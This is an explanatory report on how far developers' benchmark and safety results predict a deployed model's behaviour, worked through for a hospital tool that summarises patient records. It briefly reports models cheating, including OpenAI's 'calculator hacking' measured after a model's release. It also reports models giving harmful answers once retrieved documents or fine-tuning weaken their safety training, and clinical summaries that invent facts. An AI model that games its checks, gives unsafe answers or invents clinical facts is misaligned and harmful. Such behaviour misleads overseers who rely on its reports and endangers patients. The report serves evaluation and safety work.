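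Gemma's low figures are misleading, because it seemed safe with documents largely because it was bad at using them. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with documents that contained the answers, it refused to answer 22 per cent of the questions.

Attacks that work on a model do not always work on an application built on it either. An and colleagues developed prompts that tricked Llama 3 8B into answering harmful questions when it was given no documents. When they added the search step, most of these prompts stopped working. A developer's red-teaming may therefore find weaknesses that an application does not have, as well as miss some that it does.

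Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tried to separate the possible causes by testing five somewhat newer models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three model judges rated it unsafe.

All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information, and the fewest when the documents were random. A longer prompt is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe. Documents on the same topic made little difference to four of the models but made Qwen 2.5 clearly less safe. Qwen 2.5 refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it had documents on the topic, it gave an answer after a note that the documents did not contain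 one.

The newer results suggest that the problem with safe documents is less general than An and colleagues found, although the two teams used different questions and judges. All five of the newer models are small and have published weights. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low figures in the earlier study are a hopeful sign for larger models, but the model is now old, and GPT-4o did much worse in the same tests.

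Hospital clinicians are unlikely to ask a summarising tool how to make a weapon, so these percentages are of little use for judging the hospital's risk. They are more relevant to the bank, whose compliance tool may need to read documents that explain how criminals launder money. An analyst may have good reason to ask about them. Refusing could then be a mistake, and a developer's refusal rates do not measure how often the tool will respond correctly in such cases.

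### Further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of one kind of work. An integrator might fine-tune a model on discharge letters so that it writes in the hospital's style. Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes M itself, so the developer's results come from a different model than the one in use.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that they saw this with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, and that other researchers have since seen it in several model families. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, where a refusal normally begins, so a small change to the model can undo it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026),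 citing Qi and colleagues and later work, reports that 100 harmless examples can be enough to do severe damage. A filter for harmful training material will not prevent this, because the examples contain nothing harmful.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave outside that task, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025 work cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026).

Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found no significant safety benefit overall from the medical training. One medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its original, while three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. A likely reason is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering,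 which can make it less likely to refuse. The tests used instructions to a robot that looks after patients, so they do not show how the same models would summarise records. But a hospital should not take a "medical" label as evidence that a model is safe, and an integrator that fine-tunes a model needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### How well test scores predict results in use

The comparisons so far have been between tests. A deployer also wants to know whether models that score well do good work in practice.

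Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 on which 96 versions and settings of models had scores for all 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional writing or handling a bank's customers, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other. A buyer who has seen only exam-style scores can therefore make a decent guess at which models will do better on work-like tests.

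The correlation is strong partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu extracted a general factor from the 12 sets of scores, and release date accounted for about half of its variation. The correlation therefore helps a buyer more when comparing this year's model with last year's than when choosing between two released in the same month. The work-like tests are also still benchmarks, with no real customers or patients.

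Test results predict performance less reliably when the test and the task are more specific. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined whether common-sense tests predict performance on tasks that require understanding what people mean in context. It found that, after accounting for each model's size and its scores on other tests, some common-sense tests helped to predict the results and others did not, and that a test's name was a poor guide to which would help.

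Models' performance is also uneven across medical work. *MedHELM* (2025) notes that models get almost perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but on a scale from 0 to 1, most of nine leading models of the time scored between 0.74 and 0.85 for writing clinical notes and only between 0.53 and 0.63 for administration. The administrative tests may just have been harder, so the models were not necessarily worse at administration than at writing notes. Still, a high exam score does not guarantee high scores on other hospital work.

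*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct way to check an exam-style benchmark against patient records. MedQA, the most popular medical benchmark, pairs short patient descriptions with multiple-choice questions. Researchers can match these descriptions to the records of real patients with similar conditions and see whether a model's accuracy on the questions predicts its accuracy on the records. Proof-of-concept experiments with real clinical data found significant gaps between what popular medical benchmarks are supposed to measure and what they do measure. Licensing exams work for human doctors because examiners have spent decades learning what they can infer about a candidate from a pass, and nobody has comparable experience with models.

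The people who use an application can matter even more than the material. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek. They randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told the rest to use whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

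When the models received the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than participants who didn't use them. Participants often left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. Many participants then failed to include the right suggestion in their final answer.

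Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that a model's score on them was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used it. In several cases the model scored over 80 per cent and its users below 20. Tests with patients simulated by another model predicted users' results little better.

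The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The hospital's tool also reads the record directly, so it does not depend on a member of the public to describe the problem. But a clinician can overlook a correct warning in a summary, just as the participants overlooked correct suggestions, and testing the model alone would not show how often that happens.

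The most direct evidence about real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the model's last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often the new model misbehaved and, after its release, compared that rate with the rate in ChatGPT. They also checked how well one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted changes in misbehavior.

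The comparison focused on kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. For those that both methods covered, difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while replayed conversations did so 92 per cent of the time. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding rare and serious failures, but they are poor for estimating how often ordinary ones will happen.

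Even replay's estimates were generally only within a factor of two to five of the true rate, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The estimate for one form of cheating, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the true figure was 35.2.

The largest errors arose because the test did not perfectly reproduce the scaffold, meaning the tools and software around the model. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release, so the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, but the rates still differed. Without the scaffold mismatch, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Since OpenAI had this much difficulty predicting the behaviour of its own product, an outside hospital relying on OpenAI's published figures should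 expect to do worse. The study also left out business customers, applications that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and all conversations with attached files. More than one of these exclusions would apply to a hospital tool that reads attached letters.

### What a deployer can take from a developer's results

A developer's results are good for drawing up a shortlist of models. When An and colleagues added documents to their tests, the ranking of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same, and Zhu's correlations suggest that rankings by ability do too. But the shortlist should contain more than one model. In the newer retrieval study, Qwen 2.5 was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when a document contained the harmful answer.

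A model's reported weaknesses also suggest what to test first. An and colleagues found that many questions that drew unsafe answers from a model without documents still drew unsafe answers when the model had documents. Because Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor, a hospital considering it could start by testing it on records that say nothing about allergies.

The rest of the results deserve more weight the more closely the application resembles what the developer tested. The hospital can ask its supplier whether the tool uses the version of the model that the developer tested, whether anyone has fine-tuned it, and whether the tool gives the model the whole patient record or only parts of it. The hospital can also look at the test questions. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku, and they present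 a search tool that takes a description of a use and finds relevant questions in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. If a search for questions that use long, disorganised patient records finds almost nothing, a high score on "medical summarisation" is weak evidence that the hospital's tool will handle such records well.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends asking four questions about any published score. Could the model have seen the test during training? Would the scoring catch a wrong answer that looks right? Who ran the test, with what scaffold and on what kind of work? How does the system do on the same test when the tasks come from the buyer's own past work? The advice is for software teams, but a hospital could answer the last question by running the tool on old records and having clinicians check the summaries.

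A hospital cannot get a reliable error rate for its own tool from the developer. Suppose the developer reports that 2 per cent of its model's summaries contain an invented fact. If the true rate in the hospital could be up to five times higher or lower, which is about the margin that OpenAI's researchers often had with their own product, it would lie between 0.4 and 10 per cent. A hospital that produces 500 summaries a day would then have between 2 and 50 faulty ones each day. Clinicians might reasonably skim for errors if there were 2, but they would need to check every summary against the record if there were 50.

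## What testing one use in depth requires, and how many cases it takes

To measure its own error rate, the hospital must decide what to test and then test enough cases to show that failures are rare enough for its needs. Even if a test of 3,000 cases finds no failures, a busy hospital could still have 200 failures a year.

### The parts of a deep test

The test starts from the statement of intended use. "Summarises patient records" is too vague to test. A better statement might say that the tool writes a one-page summary of an adult's letters, notes and test results for a doctor in an outpatient clinic, who can open the full record. Testers know from this to leave out children's records and to let the doctors in the test open the full record. Staff also know that nobody has checked the tool for use in an emergency department. NIST wants more organisations to work this way. ANSI's *NIST Seeks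 Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute, describes a draft method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives.

The inputs should be a random sample of the hospital's own records, including the long, disorganised and badly scanned ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that finding no failures on one kind of input puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. If a tool fails only on handwritten letters, a test without any will find no failures, however large it is.

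Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real queries. Their designers meant them to be unusual, but a hospital that borrows a ready-made test set may unintentionally test with prompts that are unlike its users' real queries. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST now separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, which is the figure the hospital needs.

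Testers should also define errors for the task before scoring. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 types of medical error, drawn from earlier research and revised with a panel of clinicians. They include wrong doses, omitted steps, unjustified confidence and missed contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment). The hospital could start from such a list, drop the types that do not apply to summaries and rank the rest by severity. A missing penicillin allergy might go in the top group and a misspelt clinic name in the bottom one. Without a ranking, testers would score a tool that makes 30 spelling mistakes as worse than one that leaves out ten allergies.

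Experts do not always agree on severity. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers to medical questions. For each of 117 answers, two clinical reviewers judged whether the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, and they agreed in only 69 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence. Without these, agreement rose to 84 per cent. The hospital should decide how to score such errors before it knows how many its tool makes.

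An overall rate can hide a group of patients for whom the tool works badly, such as those whose letters came from another hospital in a different format. Drug-safety specialists face the same problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how they can calculate separate limits on the risk of a side effect by age and gender. The hospital can likewise calculate separate limits for any group it has reason to worry about.

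Testing the components separately helps the hospital find the cause of an error. In an invented example, the finished summaries leave out 5 per cent of recorded allergies. The search step misses 4 per cent of the letters that mention an allergy, and the model leaves out 1 per cent of the allergies it receives, so rewriting the model's instructions will barely help. The hospital still needs to test the whole application, because components that work well separately can fail when combined.

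It also needs to test the tool with its clinicians, since the errors that get past them matter most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of summaries contain a serious error and clinicians catch three errors in four. Then 0.5 per cent of summaries will mislead someone. A better model might halve the tool's error rate, but if clinicians came to trust it and caught only one error in four, the figure would rise to 0.75 per cent. The hospital can measure the real figures by mixing summaries with known errors into a realistic clinic list and counting how many the clinicians catch. Tests with people can also reveal effects that nobody predicted, which is one reason NIST uses them, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

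Test results go out of date when the supplier updates the model, the hospital changes its record system, or clinicians start using the summaries for a new purpose. After each change, the hospital should rerun a fixed set of cases to see whether anything has got worse. It should also add new cases, so that nobody can tune the tool to the old ones.

Running the same case several times shows how much the tool's output varies, but it cannot replace testing new cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which having a model answer each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of its average score by a third. Four answers to each question reduce the variance by half. In this example, no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

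### What a test without failures shows

Suppose that a tool fails on a proportion p of cases and that the cases are independent. Its chance of getting through one case without a failure is 1 − p, so its chance of getting through n cases is

(1 − p)^n.

A tool that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of passing 30 test cases without a failure, so a clean result on 30 cases is weak evidence of safety. Its chance of passing 300 without a failure is 5 per cent.

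To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce such a result 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 per cent upper limit. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Testers who want more certainty can replace 0.05 in the full formula with a smaller number. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the full formula over the rule of three because it allows this choice.

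If a test of 3,000 cases finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. The true rate could be much lower or even zero, but if it were 0.1 per cent, a hospital that used the tool 200,000 times a year would have about 200 failures a year. A single failure in the test would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

This table shows how quickly the work grows. The case counts come from Kaur. The other two columns are illustrative and assume that a clinician spends 20 minutes checking each case and that the hospital uses the tool 200,000 times a year.

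| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Hours of checking | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100,000 | 2 |

One clinician could finish the first test in under three weeks. The last would take 50 clinicians about a year, and they would have to find no failures.

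Developers' benchmarks have the same limits. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, its rate of harmful answers to similar prompts could still be as high as 0.57 per cent. Kaur argues that developers should publish this figure instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers, and doing so would take no extra testing.

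### Dividing a fixed number of cases

Suppose a developer and a hospital can each check 3,000 cases. The developer spreads its cases evenly over 100 areas, such as law, chemistry and medical summaries, with 30 in each. The hospital uses all of its cases on medical summaries. If neither finds a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5 per cent for each of the developer's areas and 0.1 per cent for the hospital's summaries. The hospital learns nothing about the other 99 areas.

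The developer also gets a limit of about 0.1 per cent, but only for the average over all 100 areas. A model that failed on 9.5 per cent of medical summaries and nowhere else would have an average failure rate of 0.095 per cent. A developer can therefore truthfully report a low overall rate for a model that would be dangerous in this hospital.

It still makes sense for the developer to spread its cases across areas, because 30 cases in each are enough to find a large problem. A model that fails a fifth of the time in some area has a 99.9 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30 cases. The hospital needs to find much smaller problems, but in only one area.

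The same arithmetic applies to groups of patients. If a tenth of the hospital's 3,000 records came from another hospital, a clean result gives a limit of 1 per cent for that group. If one patient in 100 has a rare kidney disease, there are only 30 such records and the limit is 9.5 per cent again. The hospital can add extra records from the small groups it is most worried about. If it does, it must weight each group by its real share of patients when it calculates the overall rate.

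### Cases that are not independent

All these limits assume that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the hospital tests 60 summaries from each of 50 patients. If the tool misreads the layout of one patient's record, it may do so in many of that patient's summaries, so the sixtieth summary adds less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when two summaries of the same patient are no more alike than summaries of different patients, and 1 when all of a patient's summaries succeed or fail together. For groups of m cases, they divide the total number of cases by the design effect:

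design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration and not measured, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95. The 3,000 summaries then give as much information as about 760 independent cases, and the limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.4 per cent. The higher limit would allow 800 failures a year instead of 200.

Testing more summaries of the same patients would hardly help. Even 30,000 summaries, ten times as many, would give only as much information as about 970 independent cases, and no number of summaries could give more than 1,000 would. If the hospital tested one summary from each of 760 patients, it would learn as much as from the original 3,000 summaries, with a quarter of the checking.

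Kaur warns that using an effective number of cases in the zero-failure formula is only a rule of thumb. A fuller calculation uses a beta-binomial model, in which each patient has a different failure rate. With the same figures, this model gives a limit of about 0.2 per cent, still twice the limit for independent cases.

Real correlations can be much higher than 0.05. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between results on questions about the same rule averaged 0.896, so the benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. For a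 model that scored 75 per cent, the margin of error was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions were treated as independent.

These are different tasks, so they do not show what the correlation would be for patient summaries. The hospital can estimate that correlation from a small pilot. If it cannot, the safest course is to use each patient only once.

### When a model does the scoring

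Even a fairly good model judge can badly distort the rate of a rare error.

Suppose that 2 per cent of summaries contain an error, and that the judge flags 80 per cent of the faulty summaries (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of the sound ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 summaries, 20 are faulty and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. In total it flags 65, which gives an error rate of 6.5 per cent, more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged summaries are sound.

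Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In terms of errors, it is

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here this gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2 per cent.

The formula works only if the hospital knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which it can learn only by having experts check some of the same summaries. Small mistakes in these two figures matter a great deal. If the hospital thought the specificity was 96 per cent instead of 95, its corrected error rate would be 3.3 per cent, and at 94 per cent it would be 0.7 per cent.

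Suppose that experts check 200 sound summaries and the judge passes 190 of them. The textbook formula for a margin of error is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1, so *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. Here, the Wilson interval for the judge's specificity is about 91 to 97 per cent. Even if the hospital knew the sensitivity exactly, the corrected error rate could be anything from zero to about 5 per cent.

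The judge's sensitivity is harder to measure because faulty summaries are rare. At an error rate of 2 per cent, experts would have to read about 5,000 summaries to find 100 faulty ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of errors differs between the expert-checked sample and the test, as long as the judge is equally good at recognising them in both. The hospital could therefore create faulty summaries by planting errors in sound ones. But if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the hospital will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

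The experts could instead check a random sample of summaries and count the errors themselves. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a judge gives a more precise estimate than this for the same number of expert checks. By their formula, if the true error rate is 2 per cent and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 98 per cent. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough to beat human checking alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

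A judge is often better at finding rare errors than at counting them. In the example above, experts who read the 65 flagged summaries would find 16 of the 20 errors. If they read 65 randomly chosen summaries instead, they would find one or two. The hospital could use the judge to collect examples of errors, and have experts read a random sample to measure how often they occur.

The hospital should also recheck the judge whenever it changes the model behind its tool. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Correcting the scores with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. A hospital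 that made this mistake could switch to a less accurate model and believe it had improved the tool.

Asking the same judge model to rate an item again does little to correct its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

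### How well model judges agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks. In the 13 compared on simple agreement, judges agreed with experts 66 to 96 per cent of the time, with a median of 83 per cent. Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

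These figures are encouraging for common errors but can mislead when errors are rare. The judge in the earlier example agrees with experts on 94.7 per cent of summaries, well above the median in the review, yet reports more than three times the true error rate. A judge that passed every summary would agree with experts on 98 per cent of them while missing every error. The hospital should ask for a judge's sensitivity and specificity rather than its agreement rate.

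Agreement also depends on whether the judge must match any one expert or the majority. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority only 51 per cent. Matching any one expert is easier because more answers count as right when the experts differ.

For summaries, the results vary with how the judge works. A judge that checked accounts of patients' hospital stays statement by statement agreed with experts on 89 per cent of 13,290 statements. In another study, judges did poorly at detecting hallucinations and repetition in clinical summaries. Judges can also mistake fluent writing for accurate writing, and Li and colleagues warn that a judge from the same family as the model it assesses may share that model's blind spots. The hospital would do better to have a judge from another family compare each statement with the record than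 to ask for a mark out of ten.

Farrow and colleagues tested more directly what judges miss. They took answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, planted one error in each answer and had a model judge score both versions against the same rubric, a list of points that a good answer should meet or avoid. On HealthBench, which has rubrics written by clinicians, the original scored higher at a rate of 0.599, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1. On all three benchmarks, the most common outcome was a tie.

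Wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target, were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, although clinicians strongly agreed that these errors could change a patient's treatment. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version. This is probably because a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every wrong number that might appear.

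Adding criteria for known types of error helped judges catch 91 per cent of invented evidence and 62 per cent of treatment errors, though they also flagged some real evidence as invented. Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results, using answers where the rubric had missed the error. This caught about 78 per cent of the planted errors but also flagged something in 55 per cent of the original answers. Some of these flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors.

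Summaries should be easier to check than answers to open questions, because the judge can compare every dose in the summary with the patient's record. But checking each statement in the summary will not reveal what it left out. To find omissions, the judge needs a list of what the summary should have included, and an expert may have to write it.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that even one in 100,000 cases is too many. As the table showed, ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 cases without a failure, and more if the cases are clustered or the judge is imperfect, so the hospital has to use other methods as well.

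One approach is to test the cases most likely to cause the failure. Kaur compares ordinary sampling with a red-teaming campaign in which testers learn from each attempt. In Kaur's hypothetical example, the campaign succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous system and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much if a dangerous system failed once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often.

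The hospital could write test records that make an allergy easy to miss, for example by mentioning it only in a ten-year-old letter, listing it under the drug's brand name, or placing it next to a prescription for the same drug. It should then try the records on a tool it knows is weak. If the weak tool passes, the records are too easy and a clean result means little. The test is equally useless if good tools fail it as often as bad ones. Because the hospital chose these records for their difficulty, the share that a tool gets wrong is not its failure rate in the clinic.

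Another method is to limit the tool's use. Suppose that 5 per cent of records contain handwritten letters and that these records cause half of all serious failures. Excluding them would halve the number of serious failures, whereas testing another 3,000 cases without a failure would only halve the upper limit on the estimated failure rate. The hospital could also have the software copy allergies from the official allergy list, so that the model cannot omit or invent one.

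Monitoring adds more cases than any test could include, and NIST sees a growing need for it alongside testing before release. Suppose clinicians check 60 random summaries every week. If the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent after an update, they would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure within four weeks. They would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 summaries, so the hospital also needs an easy way for staff to report mistakes.

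An absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety if nobody is looking for harm. A clinician who never opens the full record won't notice or report an allergy that the summary left out. When a treatment appears to have caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

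## A hospital testing summaries of patient records

Hospitals testing AI summaries of patients' records have found several kinds of error that could harm patients. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes on 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. One summary listed follow-up with a rheumatologist and a neurologist, which the note never mentioned. A family doctor who believed the summary might not refer the patient to either. Another summary reported a positive result from an examination that helps doctors tell whether a stroke is causing dizziness, but the note said the result was negative. A third left out a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose.

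A summary can also mislead by getting the order of events wrong. Two of GPT-4's summaries presented an interim plan as the final one. One listed laboratory results and psychiatric advice that staff still had to follow up, although the doctors had since decided that the patient could safely go home. The opposite mistake, repeating an early "safe for discharge" that doctors later withdrew, would be more dangerous.

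Sometimes a summary gets only the severity of a condition wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. The stenosis was recorded as severe in the cardiology note but as moderate in the summary. Severe stenosis may require a new valve, while doctors often only monitor a moderate case.

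An invented reason can be harder to spot than an invented event. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example of an AI summary in which a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. In the simulated family-practice record, the doctor increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the disease was worse. A reader would have little reason to doubt the summary, because worsening diabetes is a common reason to raise the dose.

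Medical exams do not test for these errors, because candidates do not have to find the important facts in years of notes and cannot lose marks by leaving out an allergy. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* cites a score of 90 per cent for GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, but only 33 per cent of GPT-4's emergency department summaries were free of errors. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a summary of over 200 words has many more chances to go wrong than a question with one answer. But nobody could have used the exam score to work out how many summaries would contain errors.

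### Fixed tasks at Stanford

Stanford Medicine has published an unusually full account of how it tests ChatEHR, its tool that lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's electronic health record (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Stanford built ChatEHR around outside companies' models, so it is both integrator and deployer. If a record is too long for the model, ChatEHR splits it and processes the pieces in parallel. Gringras's experiments suggest that this kind of scaffold needs particular care.

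Stanford used early results from MedHELM to help choose its models. MedHELM is a collection of 37 benchmarks built around a list of 121 medical tasks checked by clinicians. The tasks range from writing notes and answering patients to administration, so the results are much more relevant to a hospital than exam scores. But Shah and colleagues argue that no set of benchmarks can cover every use of a tool like ChatEHR. When they later sorted clinicians' real queries into 849 kinds of medical task, only ten of the 20 most common matched a task on MedHELM's list. Even for tasks that match, the benchmark results would not show how well ChatEHR performs with Stanford's own records and instructions.

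Stanford therefore runs its own tests of ChatEHR, which differ for its two main types of use. One type is an automation, which applies the same instructions to the same kinds of data every time. For example, an automation might check which patients could move to a less intensive ward. Because the task does not change, experts can decide the right answers in advance.

For each new automation, staff build a test set of patients, with the relevant parts of their records, the instructions and clinicians' answers. They rerun it whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model, and use the scores to decide whether to change models. From time to time they extract some of the same patients' data again and compare it with the original. A difference may mean that ChatEHR is failing to retrieve some documents, or that hospital staff have started to record information differently. Rerunning the model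 on stored copies alone would not reveal either problem.

Clinicians who use an automation can mark whether they agree with it, and staff add these judgements to the test set. Stanford also tracks what happens to patients afterwards. Clinicians agreed with 81 per cent of the suggestions from an automation that looks for patients who might benefit from hospice care, but only 20 per cent of the patients they confirmed were later referred to inpatient hospice. A test of accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to how much the automation changed patients' care.

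Stanford worked out this process in two pilots in 2024. The first ran for six weeks in an ear, nose and throat clinic and summarised a year of notes for 29 patients before their appointments with three physicians. The physicians could use about two-thirds of the summaries. The second drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from medicines, measurements and other data that staff had recorded during the shift. Six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm, and only one-eighth were usable.

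These pilots were small. If each of the 29 patients had one summary, the true share of usable clinic summaries could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths, but even the low end is far above one-eighth. A hospital that tested only the clinic summaries and then gave nurses a similar tool would have made a serious mistake, even though both tools summarise patient records.

### Open questions and 719 summaries

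ChatEHR's other main use is a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient. Nobody can prepare correct answers to questions they can't predict, so Stanford monitors the logs instead. It also requires users to watch a training video, which tells them to check the answers before relying on them for decisions.

In July 2025, during a pilot of the chat window, Shah and colleagues analysed 447 summaries and found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. Stanford's leaders saw the pilot results in August and allowed the hospital to offer the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians from September 9. Shah and colleagues do not mention a maximum acceptable error rate, so it is unclear what result would have stopped the launch.

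They then took a 10 per cent sample of conversations up to December 1, which contained 719 summaries. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. If the sample is representative, ChatEHR produced about 7,200 summaries in these 12 weeks, containing nearly 17,000 unsupported claims, or about 200 a day.

The errors were not evenly spread. If 2.33 errors per summary occurred at random, about a third of summaries would have no more than one, by the usual formula for random counts:

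(1 + 2.33) × e^(−2.33) ≈ 0.32.

The actual share was about half, so the errors must be concentrated in the other summaries. The hospital could look for what those summaries have in common, such as being based on very long records, and warn users about it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each summary against the patient's record. Software first split both into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it then retrieved up to 200 pieces of the record that were closest in meaning. Gemini judged whether this material directly supported every clinically relevant fact in the summary. Further instructions directed a model to sort the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies, and to rate the harm the summary could cause from 1 to 5.

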